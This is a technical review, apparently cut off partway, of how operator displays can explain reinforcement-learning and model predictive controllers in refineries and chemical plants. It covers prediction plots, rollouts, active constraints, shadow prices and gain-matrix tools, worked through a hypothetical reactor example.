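# Explanation displays for reinforcement-learning and neural process controllers

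## What does an operator need to know about a learned controller before taking over?

Refineries and chemical plants run for months at a stretch under automatic control. A few operators in a control room watch the process on the screens of a distributed control system (DCS), the computer network that reads the plant's instruments and drives its valves. Most of the time they adjust targets and answer alarms. When the automatic control fails, does something they judge wrong, or meets a condition it wasn't designed for, they take over and run the process by hand.

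Some plants now give part of this work to learned controllers. Engineers train a neural network to respond to the plant's measurements instead of writing the control rules by hand. They often use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries moves, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts itself until the total reward is high. Training produces a large set of numerical weights that an operator cannot interpret. An explanation display is a screen meant to help the operator understand the controller's behavior. It might show where the controller is taking the plant, which limits and measurements led to a move, or whether the plant has drifted from the conditions used in training. How much of this an operator needs depends on where the controller sits in the plant and how it chooses its moves.

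### The layers of control

The lowest level of control consists of single loops, each of which holds one measurement, such as the level in a tank, at a target by moving one valve. Most loops use the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule, which starts from the valve position that suits steady running and adds three corrections, one for the present error, one for the error accumulated so far and one for the error's rate of change (Brandner and Lucia, 2025, *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*). An operator can reconstruct any move of a PID loop from the trend of its one measurement. The rule has no term for limits, so engineers can keep a temperature below its maximum only indirectly, through tuning.

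Model predictive control (MPC) sits above the loops and handles many variables together. It sets manipulated variables (MVs), such as a feed rate, to keep controlled variables (CVs), such as a temperature, at target or within limits. Plant staff often call it advanced process control (APC). An economic optimiser may sit above it and choose the most profitable operating point. A 2012 lecture from Statoil, the Norwegian oil company, places production scheduling, refinery planning and corporate planning above the optimisers. The operator can intervene at several of these layers by changing an MPC limit, dropping a variable, switching the MPC off or putting a single loop in manual.

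A learned controller can sit at almost any level of the control hierarchy, and its position determines what the operator has to take over. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) describe research in which RL tunes PID loops, schedules their set points, or passes economic schedules to a lower-level MPC. If the learned controller only sends set points, the loops below it keep working after someone switches it off, but if it moves the valves itself, the operator has to take over moving them.

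### How MPC and a learned policy choose a move

At every time step an MPC controller takes the latest measured state x₀ and searches for the sequence of moves u₀, u₁, … that minimises

F(x_N) + Σ ℓ(x_k, u_k), subject to x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k) and g(x_k, u_k) ≤ 0.

Here f is a model of the plant, ℓ is the cost of each step, F is a cost on the final state and g represents the limits. The controller applies u₀, discards the rest, measures again and repeats. The MPC that Brandner and Lucia used as a benchmark had a horizon of 30 steps of 30 seconds, so at any moment it held 15 minutes of planned moves and predicted temperatures. The solution also shows which constraints are active, meaning which limits the chosen operating point touches, and many solvers return each limit's shadow price, the gain in the objective from relaxing it by one unit. All of this is available before the first valve moves,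 so a display only has to draw it. When Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) studied MPC operators for *The MPC elucidator*, however, displays relied on tables of numbers.

A learned controller computes a = π(s), where the policy π is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the current state s directly to an action a. The optimisation happens during training, so running the controller takes one pass through the network. Brandner and Lucia point out that the resulting action carries no information about future decisions. The network also doesn't contain a list of limits. In practice, engineers mostly put limits into the reward as penalties, so a limit of 150 °C shapes the weights during training but isn't stored as a number that a display could retrieve.

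The missing limits affect control as well as display. Brandner and Lucia trained 288 ordinary RL controllers on a simulated polymerisation reactor. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches, and the best of those still broke a limit in 1.54% of the states it visited. More generally, Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) write in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that constraint handling is inherent in MPC but hard to achieve in RL, and that a learned policy generalises poorly to plant conditions unlike those of its training (out-of-distribution states).

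This contrast has exceptions. Many RL methods also train a value function, which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines as an estimate of the return to expect from a state. A display can show this estimate as a score, but it does not include a trajectory. If engineers keep the training simulator, they can run the policy forward on it to produce a simulated future, called a rollout, though the controller does not use the rollout to choose its actions. Designers can also build in structure from the start. In Brandner and Lucia's own proposal, the network chooses 14 parameters of a written operating recipe, which an operator can read and ordinary PID loops carry out. In the same simulation, those controllers broke no limits and finished batches more than an hour faster than a hand-tuned recipe did.

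### A reactor that cuts its feed early

A hypothetical reactor runs steadily at 146 °C, against a limit of 150 °C. It takes in 10 tonnes of feed an hour, and its cooling valve is 96% open. The cooling water is forecast to warm by 8 °C. Once the plant has settled, each degree of warming in the water raises the reactor temperature by 1 °C, each additional percentage point of valve opening lowers it by 0.5 °C, and each additional tonne per hour of feed raises it by 4 °C. The learned controller opens the valve fully and cuts the feed by 0.5 t/h. Every reading on the console is still normal, and the operator asks why the controller made these changes.

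Left alone, the reactor would settle at 154 °C. The last 4% of valve travel takes off 2 °C and the feed cut takes off another 2 °C, which leaves it exactly at the limit. The controller's rule for the size of the cut, in t/h, is

max(0, T + c − 0.5(100 − v) − 150) / 4

where T is the temperature, c the forecast warming and v the valve opening, all read just before the move. With these numbers it gives (146 + 8 − 2 − 150)/4 = 0.5. If the valve can absorb the warming alone, the cut is zero.

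The policy outputs only two numbers, a valve position and a feed rate. A model predictive controller (MPC) might make the same move, but it would also have a predicted temperature curve climbing towards 150 °C and a record that the temperature limit and the valve's travel limit were both binding. In a real network, the policy's rule would be spread across thousands of weights. Because this reactor is invented, the rule is visible and anyone can check an explanation against it.

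The operator's doubt is also reasonable, because if the cooling water never warms, the same move cools the reactor to 142 °C and the plant loses half a tonne an hour with no benefit.

### What runs in plants, and what operators see

The fullest public record comes from a butadiene distillation column at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes because neither PID nor APC had worked. The control company Yokogawa trained an RL controller on a simulated column. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes the rollout. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. In January and February 2022, the controller ran the valves directly for 35 days without a manual takeover. It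 has now been in service for more than four years and uses about 40% less steam than manual control did. Fixed rules limit its moves, the old alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch it off.

Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that Yokogawa has since put several coordinated RL agents in direct control of acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, and that early results show 10–15% less amine and steam use and far fewer manual interventions. In North America and Europe the most visible supplier is Imubit, which trains an RL controller on a neural-network simulator built from years of plant data and connects it through the site's APC or DCS. A 2025 article in the trade magazine PTQ, written by staff of Imubit and of Big West Oil, a Utah refinery, reports more than 90 refining applications.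 Imubit also lists closed-loop control of a catalytic cracking unit at the Central European company MOL, and a 2025 partnership to do the same at Preem's Lysekil refinery in Sweden.

Other systems that the trade press groups with these leave the operator in a different position. At Evonik's Oxeno business, neural models recommend operating points through a dashboard at Marl and Antwerp, as Evonik described in November 2026. The operator decides, so there is no controller to take over from. Honeywell's Experion Cognition uses AI agents to handle abnormal situations and is still a proof of concept at one site in Abu Dhabi (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, 2026). Honeywell has not said that the product contains a learned controller, but expects it to widen each operator's scope and let less experienced people run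 plants. Both changes would make a forced takeover harder.

Suppliers have published much less about operator displays than about steam savings. The accounts of Yokkaichi and Fadhili don't describe the displays. Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production* is the exception. It describes a console application that shows controller status, projected moves and predicted trajectories, and lets operators change constraints and move limits. A model predictive controller could show nearly the same information. PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes charts that rank the influence of each variable, but presents them as a tool for engineers.

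### What a takeover demands

Many of the takeovers that practitioners describe are voluntary. In *Switching off*, the control consultant Boder lists the reasons operators give up on conventional MPC: the model has drifted, a constraint that matters to them is missing, their shift missed the training, the controller relieves a constraint with a combination of moves they dislike, or they prefer to run the unit by hand. A display could help when a correct move looks wrong. It could also confirm that the model is bad and the controller should be switched off, which is just as useful. It will do little for operators who enjoy manual control.

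Whether the takeover is voluntary or forced, the operator first has to recognize whether one is needed. If the controller cuts the reactor's feed while every reading is normal, the cut could be preventing a later problem or could be a fault, and no alarm will show which. Operators faced the same uncertainty at Yokkaichi. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

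The operator also needs to know the state of the plant, including how much room remains before it reaches its limits. In Hebert's *Under the Hood with MPC* (2012), Richard McCormick, who installs such systems, says that MPC removes the safety cushion operators normally keep between the process and its limits. An operator who takes over from such a controller therefore starts close to those limits. After the controller's last move, the reactor still reads 146 °C, but the cooling valve has no travel left and the temperature is rising toward 150 °C.

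The operator also needs to know what the controller was doing and why. Boder was once called to a refinery cracking unit whose optimiser had long been idle. Over time the operators had tightened so many limits that the controllers had no freedom to move, and nobody on shift had realised that this was why the optimiser was idle. With a learned controller, it may not even be obvious which controller is running. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL controller on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. If a storage temperature leaves its permitted band, the older rule-based control takes over automatically, and the RL controller resumes once the temperature is back within the band. An operator who steps in during such an episode and attributes the latest moves to the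 wrong controller will draw the wrong conclusions from them.

For the first move, an operator needs to know how far to adjust a variable as well as in which direction. McCormick warns that operators "easily and quickly lose the feeling" for how far to move variables once MPC goes out of service. In the reactor, an operator who sees nothing wrong may restore the feed to 10 t/h, which sends the temperature to 152 °C. The operator needs to know that feed is the only variable they can still adjust, and that each degree of margin requires cutting the feed by 0.25 t/h.

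Finally, the operator has to hold the plant steady for as long as the controller is out. Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that the controller can work the two valves at the same time but a person cannot. Operators ran that column by hand until 2022, but after four years of automatic control their manual skill has presumably faded, much as McCormick describes for MPC. A display cannot restore that skill, but operators can practice offline. At Big West, they rehearse feed changes and cooling disruptions on an offline copy of the learned controller's model.

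### Four things to measure

A display can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, so it matters which outcome an evaluation measures. Performance is what happens to the plant, including the peak temperature after the takeover, the time it takes to become steady, and whether the operator's first move was in the right direction. Understanding is whether operators can predict the controller's next move or say what would have changed its last one. Trust is their willingness to leave the controller in charge. Confidence is how sure they are that they understand the controller and can step in.

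Published evidence on learned controllers is almost entirely about operators' trust and confidence. One of the Yokkaichi staff puts the controller's reliability at 100%. In *Deep Learning Process control*, Imubit quotes a board operator who says the prediction plots mean he always understands which moves are coming, but nobody reports having tested his predictions. The 35 days without a takeover are good evidence about the controller, but they don't show how well operators can take over. Time in service, which Statoil wanted at 99% or more for its MPC, is also weak evidence of understanding, because operators may leave a controller on out of habit or reluctance to touch it.

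A true explanation can satisfy an operator without preparing them to take over. Suppose a reactor's display shows that the controller cut the feed because of the cooling-water forecast. That may be enough to make the operator feel informed and leave the controller running. But the display doesn't show that the cooling valve is now fully open. If the controller trips ten minutes later, the operator may try to increase cooling when the valve can't open any further.

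## How can a display show where the controller is taking the plant?

Operators already judge where a plant is heading from trend charts, which plot each measurement against time. In *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators’ performance in process industries*, eleven people dealt with disturbances in a simulated plant, and they typically checked the trend panel before moving a control. The obvious place to show a prediction is therefore on the trend chart, to the right of the latest reading. An MPC controller can supply the prediction from its own calculation, but a learned controller stores no plan. Engineers have to produce its prediction by another method, and each method has its own errors.

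### Prediction plots on an MPC console

A prediction plot usually has a vertical line marking the present. The measured history of a CV, such as the reactor temperature, is to the left of the line, and the path that the controller's plant model predicts is to the right. Horizontal lines mark the limits. A second chart underneath does the same for an MV, such as a valve position, showing its past values and then the planned moves. The planned moves form a staircase because each position holds until the next step. Both charts end at the horizon, the furthest point the controller calculates. If the horizon is too short, the operator sees a temperature still climbing at the edge of the chart and can't tell where it will stop.

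Only the first step of the staircase goes to the plant. The controller in a Honeywell patent for an MPC operator display, *Multivariable process matrix display and methods regarding same*, calculates 60 to 120 future moves at each cycle. At the next cycle, most industrial MPC compares the new measurement with the value the model predicted for that moment and shifts the whole predicted path by the difference. Suppose the reactor's cooling valve is fully open, the predicted temperature ends at 150 °C, and the next reading is half a degree above the prediction. The path now ends at 150.5 °C, and the new plan cuts the feed by a further 0.125 t/h. An operator who remembers the old plan may think the controller is behaving erratically, though it has only taken account of one more reading.

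The plan also changes when someone moves a limit or a new forecast arrives, because the prediction is calculated from both. The calculation normally holds unmeasured disturbances constant at their current estimates, and it assumes the operator won't change the targets or limits. The plot rarely shows these assumptions. An easy way to test them is to draw the path predicted 15 minutes ago over the temperature measured since then. If the two lines have kept diverging throughout the shift, the operator has reason to doubt the current prediction too.

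### Producing a prediction for a policy without a plan

The most direct substitute is a rollout on the simulator used to train the policy. The software passes the plant's current state to the policy, applies the resulting move to the simulator and advances the simulation by one time step. It then repeats the process from the new simulated state. Thirty 30-second steps give a 15-minute forecast.

The rollout has to include everything that can change the policy's output before it reaches the valve, such as the fixed rules at Yokkaichi or the fallback controller at Darmstadt. Otherwise, it would show moves that the plant will never receive.

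The simulator also needs a starting value for every quantity it models, including temperatures and compositions that no instrument measures. Yokogawa's *HMI of Mirror Plant for Facilitating Forecast of Plant Operation* describes a simulator that estimates these values in real time and shows a near-term forecast on the operator's own station. History and forecast share one screen, which the company recognises could cause confusion.

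The engineers must also supply the future disturbances. They can hold each one at its present value or use a forecast, such as the one for the reactor's cooling water. They can run the simulation many times with different disturbances and draw a band of paths instead of a line. The rollout leaves out anything the operator might do, unless the engineers script it in.

A rollout's error accumulates because each step starts from the result of the last one. Let ε be the largest error the simulator can make in one step, including any disturbance it missed. Let L be the factor by which one step of plant and policy together stretches or shrinks an existing gap between the simulated and the real temperature. After N steps the error is at most

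ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(N−1)).

With ε = 0.1 °C and N = 30, the bound is just under 1 °C if L is 0.9, 3 °C if L is 1, and 16.4 °C if L is 1.1. The bound can therefore depend more on whether the plant and its controller damp or magnify small differences than on how many minutes the forecast covers. A dashboard for indoor lettuce in *Dynamic, adaptive and modular Digital Twin framework for resource-efficient Controlled Environment Agriculture* predicts growth hourly for three and a half days, or 84 steps.

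A good controller tends to keep L small, since it pushes the temperature back towards its target. This can make a rollout look more accurate than it is. Suppose a policy holds the reactor at 146 °C, and each point of valve opening removes 1 °C in the simulator but only 0.5 °C in the real plant. If the cooling water warms by 2 °C, the policy opens the valve from 96% to 98% in the simulator, but has to open it fully in the real plant. The predicted temperature is correct, but the plot shows two points of valve travel remaining when there will be none. An operator about to take over needs the valve forecast at least as much as the temperature forecast.

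Where no simulator exists, engineers can train a network on plant records to predict the next state from the present state and move, and then run the policy on the trained network. The bound above still applies, but engineers cannot assign ε a single value, because the one-step error is likely to be small in conditions where the plant has often operated and is unknown elsewhere.

Plant records also reflect how operators ran the plant. If they opened the cooling valve every time the reactor ran hot, the records contain many hot periods with an open valve, and a model fitted without accounting for this can underestimate how well the valve cools. If nobody logged a manual action, such as a field operator opening a bypass, the model can include its effects as part of the plant's own behaviour. The rollout then assumes that people will keep doing the same things.

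The rollout can also mislead when engineers train the policy on the same learned model, as Imubit does. If the model overstates how much cooling the valve provides, the policy will have learned to rely on that cooling, and the rollout will wrongly show it succeeding. Checking whether the policy would work in the plant requires a display that uses a model from another source, or at least one that lays the old predictions over the measured trend.

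The third substitute skips the simulation. A second network, trained on records of the plant under the same policy, takes the present state and outputs, say, the temperature 5, 10 and 15 minutes from now. Its errors don't compound from step to step, but they still tend to grow with the horizon because more can happen in 15 minutes than in five. Plants already use a much simpler forecasting method. *Design and Applications of Trend Monitoring System for Critical Process Variables* describes a monitor that raises alarms based on forecasts of critical variables. It makes these forecasts with an autoregressive model, which calculates a variable's next value from its own recent ones.

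A direct predictor relies on later disturbances and operator actions resembling those in its training records, and its forecast averages over them, which can badly mislead the operator. Suppose half of all past warnings of warmer cooling water came true. After the controller's move, the reactor ends at 150 °C if the water warms and at 142 °C if it doesn't. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict the mean, 146 °C, which is also the present reading. The operator would see a flat line even though the temperature is about to rise or fall by four degrees. The predictor also goes out of date whenever engineers retrain the policy, and it leaves no intermediate steps to inspect.

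### Three paths for the reactor

The operator of the example reactor sees a temperature of 146 °C, a fully open valve and an unexplained feed cut. Suppose the cooling water warms just as the controller acts, and the reactor completes 63% of the remaining change every ten minutes. A plant model then gives three paths.

| Path | After 10 min | After 30 min | Settled | Crosses 150 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
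| No action | 151.1 °C | 153.6 °C | 154 °C | after 7 min |
| Valve fully open, feed unchanged | 149.8 °C | 151.7 °C | 152 °C | after 11 min |
| Valve fully open, feed cut by 0.5 t/h | 148.5 °C | 149.8 °C | 150 °C | never |

Plotting these curves on one chart, with the limit as a horizontal line, shows the operator why the controller acted while every reading was normal. The temperature would have passed the limit in seven minutes, or in eleven if the controller had only opened the valve. The operator can also see that the feed cut is just big enough to keep the temperature within the limit, with no margin at the end.

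Only the last path is a rollout of the policy. The display has to calculate the other two, one by holding the feed where it was and the other by holding both MVs where they were. The controller never evaluated either path. The same calculation would work for a move the operator proposes.

All three curves depend on the cooling-water forecast, so the chart should show that forecast underneath. An operator who has just heard that the cooling tower is back to normal can then see that the curves no longer apply.

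A display without a plant model would not have shown any of this. Control Global's *Future PV Values are the Future* (2012) proposes projecting a variable's path from its rate of change and the loop's deadtime, the delay before a move has any effect. This takes little computation and is useful once a change has begun. But the reactor's temperature is steady when the controller makes its move, so the projection is a flat line at 146 °C.

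### What people did with predictions

None of the main experiments on prediction displays in process control used a learned controller. Participants ran a plant by hand or dealt with its faults, so the results apply more to the minutes around an operator's takeover than to the long hours of supervision before it.

The oldest and most realistic of them, *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks* (Goillau, 1978), used a 90-gallon batch reactor at Warren Spring Laboratory in Britain. The vessel and its instruments were real, but water stood in for the chemicals and a computer calculated the reaction. Experienced operators controlled temperature and acidity by hand. Goillau gave them a chart recorder with three extra pens, which marked where the reading would be in 10, 20 and 30 seconds if its present slope continued. When the pens predicted temperature, four operators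 raised their average profit per batch from £80 to £138. When the pens predicted acidity, which changed faster, four operators raised theirs from £70 to £78, a difference that could be chance.

The first result is large for such a crude aid, but it is unclear how the pens produced the financial gain, because the temperature was not reliably steadier with them. The operators called the temperature prediction "nice" but of little practical use. Goillau suggested that they had used the information without noticing, and also that earlier trials of other aids had made them cynical. With only four operators, the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The result is still encouraging for takeovers, because the pens predicted the plant's behaviour under manual control and would keep working after an automatic controller tripped.

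Goillau also tested how far ahead a prediction should reach. Fifteen students tried to keep two unstable pointers within limits while random disturbances changed about every ten seconds. The better of his two predictors ran the simulation itself faster than real time, so its main error came from disturbances that had not yet happened. On average it cut the time outside limits by up to 70%. With the fastest-responding pointers, the best prediction length fell from about 23 seconds to about 10 as the disturbances grew. Longer prediction lines worsened control, and all but one of the students reported steering by the far end of the line, where it was least accurate. A display should therefore end the line where it stops being reliable, because operators may not discount the far end themselves.

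In an earlier pilot, Goillau had 16 students and research workers run a simulated continuous reactor. An accurate one-minute temperature prediction made no reliable difference to how much they produced, and a jittery extrapolation reduced their output. The people who had trained with a prediction line produced more in every later condition, including the one with no line, but this effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Such an effect would be useful in a plant where losing the controller might also mean losing the prediction.

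Faster recognition does not guarantee a better diagnosis. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues asked 61 chemical engineering students to find the causes of faults in a simulated depropanizer, a column that separates propane from heavier hydrocarbons. In half the tasks, a feature called Early Warning listed alarms before they went off, on average 28 seconds ahead. With the warnings, students took 124 seconds on average to answer, compared with 144 without them. Their accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 with the warnings and 0.70 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The best third of the students scored 0.94 either way, while the weakest third fell from 0.46 to 0.29 with the warnings. Even so, more than 77% of the students found the warnings helpful.

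An operator taking over may therefore realise sooner that something is wrong but still misdiagnose it. The students didn't operate any controls, so the experiment can't show whether the 20 seconds would have helped them choose a better first action or only led them to make a mistake sooner. The warnings also identified the next alarm but not its cause, whereas the three reactor paths at least connect the predicted temperature to the water, the valve and the feed.

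Some of the benefit may not need a prediction. Parush, Shtub and Shavit (2001), in *The Application of Project control Techniques to Process Control*, had people detect and handle local and system-wide faults in a simulated power plant. Time-related information significantly cut their response time, with or without a prediction. A fair test of a rollout display would therefore compare it with a good trend chart, which also keeps working after the operator takes over.

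Small changes to the trend chart can help too. In *Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System*, Yin, Pang and colleagues (2011) added explicit rates of change to trend displays used by undergraduates, and found the strongest benefit when the rate appeared as a line rather than a number. In *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface*, Yin, Wickens and colleagues (2015) studied predictive displays on the plant schematic instead of the trend chart.

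### When the controller trips

None of these experiments included a controller dropping out while people were watching a prediction of what it would do. When a controller drops out, any predicted path that depends on its later moves becomes false. An operator could still follow an MPC's last plan by hand for a few minutes, although the MPC would no longer correct it, but a policy leaves the operator only its last move.

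When the controller trips, the display should switch to a forecast of the plant with every MV held where the controller left it. If the reactor's controller trips just after its move, that forecast still ends at 150 °C, and the operator can see that the feed should stay at 9.5 t/h. If it trips just before the move, the "no action" curve becomes the live forecast, and the operator has seven minutes to act.

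This forecast needs its own accuracy check. Without the policy, nothing pushes the temperature back towards its target, so L is likely to be larger than it was in the rollouts. If the reaction releases heat, L can even exceed 1, because a hotter mixture reacts faster and heats itself further. Engineers who have compared rollouts only with the plant under automatic control will not know how many minutes of the manual forecast an operator can trust.

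## How can a display show which limits are forcing a move?

The predicted paths for the reactor show what the feed cut prevents, but they don't show which two limits made it necessary: the temperature maximum and the end of the cooling valve's travel. MPC software can read such limits from its own optimisation. A learned controller has no such optimisation, so engineers have to reconstruct which limits forced a move, and every existing method fails in some situations.

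### The linear program inside industrial MPC

Commercial MPC packages for refineries and petrochemical plants usually split the calculation into two stages. A linear program, an optimisation whose objective and limits are all linear, chooses the steady-state targets where the plant should settle. A dynamic stage then plans moves that will take the plant there smoothly. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, write the linear program as

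minimise Σ_i c_i ΔMV_i, subject to ΔCV_j = Σ_i k_ij ΔMV_i,

with a lower and an upper bound on every ΔMV_i and ΔCV_j. Here c_i is the cost of raising MV i by one unit, which is negative if the increase earns money. The gain k_ij is the eventual change in CV j when MV i rises by one unit and the other MVs stay where they are. The full table of these numbers is the gain matrix.

Because the program is linear, its solution lies at a corner of the permitted region, where limits intersect. Knowing which limits meet there largely explains the targets. The program treats MV limits as hard, since a valve can't open beyond 100%. If no combination of MVs can keep every CV within its limits, the program drops CV limits, starting with the least important, until a solution exists. The display should mark dropped limits differently from active ones, because the plant is about to cross them.

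For the reactor, suppose each tonne of feed earns a margin of $100, cooling water is free and the feed can't exceed 10 t/h. With the forecast warming and no move, the temperature would settle at 154 °C. If ΔF is the change in feed and Δv the change in valve opening, the linear program is

maximise 100 ΔF, subject to 154 + 4ΔF − 0.5Δv ≤ 150, Δv ≤ 4 and ΔF ≤ 0.

The solution is Δv = 4 and ΔF = −0.5, the same move the learned controller made. The temperature limit and the valve's travel limit are active, and the feed ceiling is not.

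The shadow price of the temperature limit is $25/h per degree, because one more degree would allow another 0.25 t/h of feed. The shadow price of valve travel is $12.50/h per percentage point, because one more point would remove 0.5 °C and allow another 0.125 t/h. Both prices hold only over a range. Two extra degrees would bring the feed back to its ceiling of 10 t/h, so a third would be worth nothing.

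A display that shows these shadow prices also has to show what kind of limit each one belongs to. An operator who sees the shadow price of the temperature limit may be tempted to raise that limit, even though it protects the vessel. The valve can't open past its physical limit, so its shadow price is useful mainly to an engineer deciding whether to buy a bigger valve.

Showing which limits are forcing a move helps an operator most when a colleague has tightened one and forgotten it. Plant staff call such a limit "clamped". Suppose someone restricted the valve to 98% last week while a technician repaired its positioner. The controller would have to cut the feed by 0.75 t/h instead of 0.5, and the forgotten restriction would cost $25/h. Elnawawi and colleagues point out that a large plant can take days or weeks to return to normal, by which time nobody may remember to release the limit.

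### Honeywell's matrix display and the MPC Elucidator

MPC consoles have long offered the gain matrix as a table, but mostly engineers used it, according to the Honeywell patent *Multivariable process matrix display and methods regarding same*. The patent describes a version meant for operators. The rows are CVs, and the columns are MVs and measured disturbances. Plus and minus signs can replace the numbers, since operators often need to know the direction of an effect first. A grey row or column marks a variable that reduces the controller's freedom, such as a CV at its limit. Another setting highlights limits that the operator could relax to help the controller, for instance when an MV is held at an operator's limit but the engineers' limit allows more. This setting would have highlighted the valve restricted to 98%.

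A small gauge beside each variable shows where its value lies between its limits. A box in the corner of the matrix shows the number of MVs free to move minus the number of CVs at or beyond a limit or held to a set point. After the reactor's move, the difference is one minus one, or zero, so the controller can still hold the temperature. If the feed also reached a minimum, the difference would fall to −1 and the box would change colour.

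Operators can also test a new limit with a "What If" button, which runs the controller once with the proposed value and shows the predictions. A separate button applies the change. A log then records the old and new values, the time and the person, and prompts for a reason. The log may be the most practical remedy for forgotten clamps, and it would work just as well with a learned controller whose limits operators can change.

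Guerlain and colleagues designed the MPC Elucidator with similar aims. They began with a cognitive task analysis, a study of the decisions operators make and the information they use, then designed displays for monitoring, diagnosing and adjusting the controller. Three of the four designers also developed a display that gives each process variable its own graphical gauge, described in a related Honeywell patent, *Process variable generalized graphical device display and methods regarding same* (Bullemer, Guerlain and Jamieson, 2005).

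There is little evidence for these designs. The patent justifies its design by citing people's ability to spot visual patterns, and the summary of the Elucidator work says that good design can improve understanding but gives no measurements. Elnawawi and colleagues heard from industry contacts that plants adopted the Elucidator less widely than expected. Years later, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)*, Ranjan and Kaisare still found few studies measuring operators' difficulties with MPC. They built a simulator for such studies, with two reactors, a separator and a screen that lists the MPC's actions in a table. That table would be a natural baseline for testing a matrix display.

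### Partial pivoting at the Burnaby refinery

The raw gain matrix can mislead because each gain gives the effect of moving one MV while the others stay still. In a running controller, the other MVs move to hold variables at their limits. *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) gives an example with scaled gains from a catalytic cracking unit at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia. Raising one MV by one unit raises a CV by 0.126. If the controller offsets this with a second MV, whose gain on that CV is only 0.0021, it has to lower the second MV by 60 units, which lowers another CV by 0.29. The controller has 44 manipulated and feedforward variables and 64 CVs, too many for anyone to trace these effects by eye.

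Partial pivoting does the tracing algebraically. It groups the free MVs with the CVs at their limits, and there are normally equal numbers of each. If K₁₁ is the block of gains between these two groups, and K₁₂ holds the gains from the MVs at limits to the same CVs, then

ΔMV_free = K₁₁⁻¹ ΔCV_limited − K₁₁⁻¹ K₁₂ ΔMV_limited.

The limits are now on the right-hand side, and the moves they cause are on the left. In the reactor, feed is free and temperature is at its limit, so K₁₁ is 4 and K₁₂ is −0.5. The formula gives ΔF = 0.25ΔT + 0.125Δv. Multiplying these coefficients by $100 gives the shadow prices.

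In a larger plant, pivoting can reverse the sign of a gain or reduce it to zero. An operator who remembers only the raw matrix may then see an MV move in the "wrong" direction and suspect a fault. The pivoted matrix would show that the direction is correct, given the limits active at the time.

Elnawawi and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia and the refinery, built tools for this operation. One shows the gain matrix as a heatmap, with positive gains in green and negative gains in red, and lets the user sort and filter it. Another, the Dynamic Constraint Map, has a row for each variable and a column for each moment. Colours show whether the variable was free, at its upper or lower limit, out of service or abandoned as infeasible. A sudden change of colour across several rows shows when the controller moved from one set of active limits to another.

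They tried the tools on two past incidents. In one, the controller had suddenly cut the feed to the cracking unit. Removing every variable whose constraint status stayed the same reduced 108 candidates to about 30. The remaining trends showed that the controller had been raising the steam to a downstream column for hours to hold a composition and a temperature within limits. The pressure drop across that column then surged, and the controller cut the feed to relieve it. In the other incident, the controller repeatedly lowered the temperature of the cracking reaction. A pressure difference had reached its limit, and lowering the temperature was another way to keep hydrocarbons from flowing backwards into the regenerator, where they could cause an explosion.

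Both explanations are convincing, but the team already had the plant engineers' accounts of what had happened. The evaluation consisted of these cases and informal feedback from engineers, with no formal usability study. The filter would also remove a limit that someone clamped two days before the incident, because its row stays one colour throughout the period under study. Elnawawi and colleagues advise checking the removed variables later for the root cause, but an operator with seven minutes before the temperature passes its limit may not have time.

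The tools also cover only the steady-state stage. They can explain why the feed target is 9.5 t/h, but not why the controller is taking ten minutes to reach it.

### Hierarchical Causal Abduction

With matrices and maps, the user has to put the explanation together. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) automate that step for MPC by combining several kinds of evidence. The optimiser supplies Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) multipliers, the general form of shadow prices. A knowledge graph records physical relations, for example that ventilation lowers a greenhouse's temperature. A causal discovery algorithm searches about three months of operating history for delayed effects, such as heating that regularly follows a drop in outdoor temperature.

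For each move, the software tests possible reasons in a fixed order, beginning with an active safety limit and ending with a match to past patterns, and accepts the first one that the evidence supports. To confirm a limit, it solves the MPC problem again without it. If the present move changes and the predicted path now crosses the removed limit, the software names that limit as the cause. A language model then puts the result into words. In one example, a greenhouse controller turns on the heating early, at 21.9 °C, well above the 18 °C minimum, because the temperature would otherwise fall to 17.5 °C by mid-morning.

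Naagarajan and colleagues compared the explanations with reference answers written by people, using an automatic score from 0 to 1 for overlap in meaning and facts. They ran the same test on LIME, a general method that estimates how much each current input contributed to a decision, and on versions of their own method with one component missing.

| Application | Full method | Without knowledge graph | Without causal discovery | Without multipliers | LIME |
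|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | 0.478 | 0.302 | 0.324 | 0.325 | 0.311 |
| Building heating and cooling | 0.394 | 0.201 | 0.216 | 0.258 | 0.225 |
| Tennessee Eastman | 0.406 | 0.393 | 0.415 | 0.391 | 0.356 |

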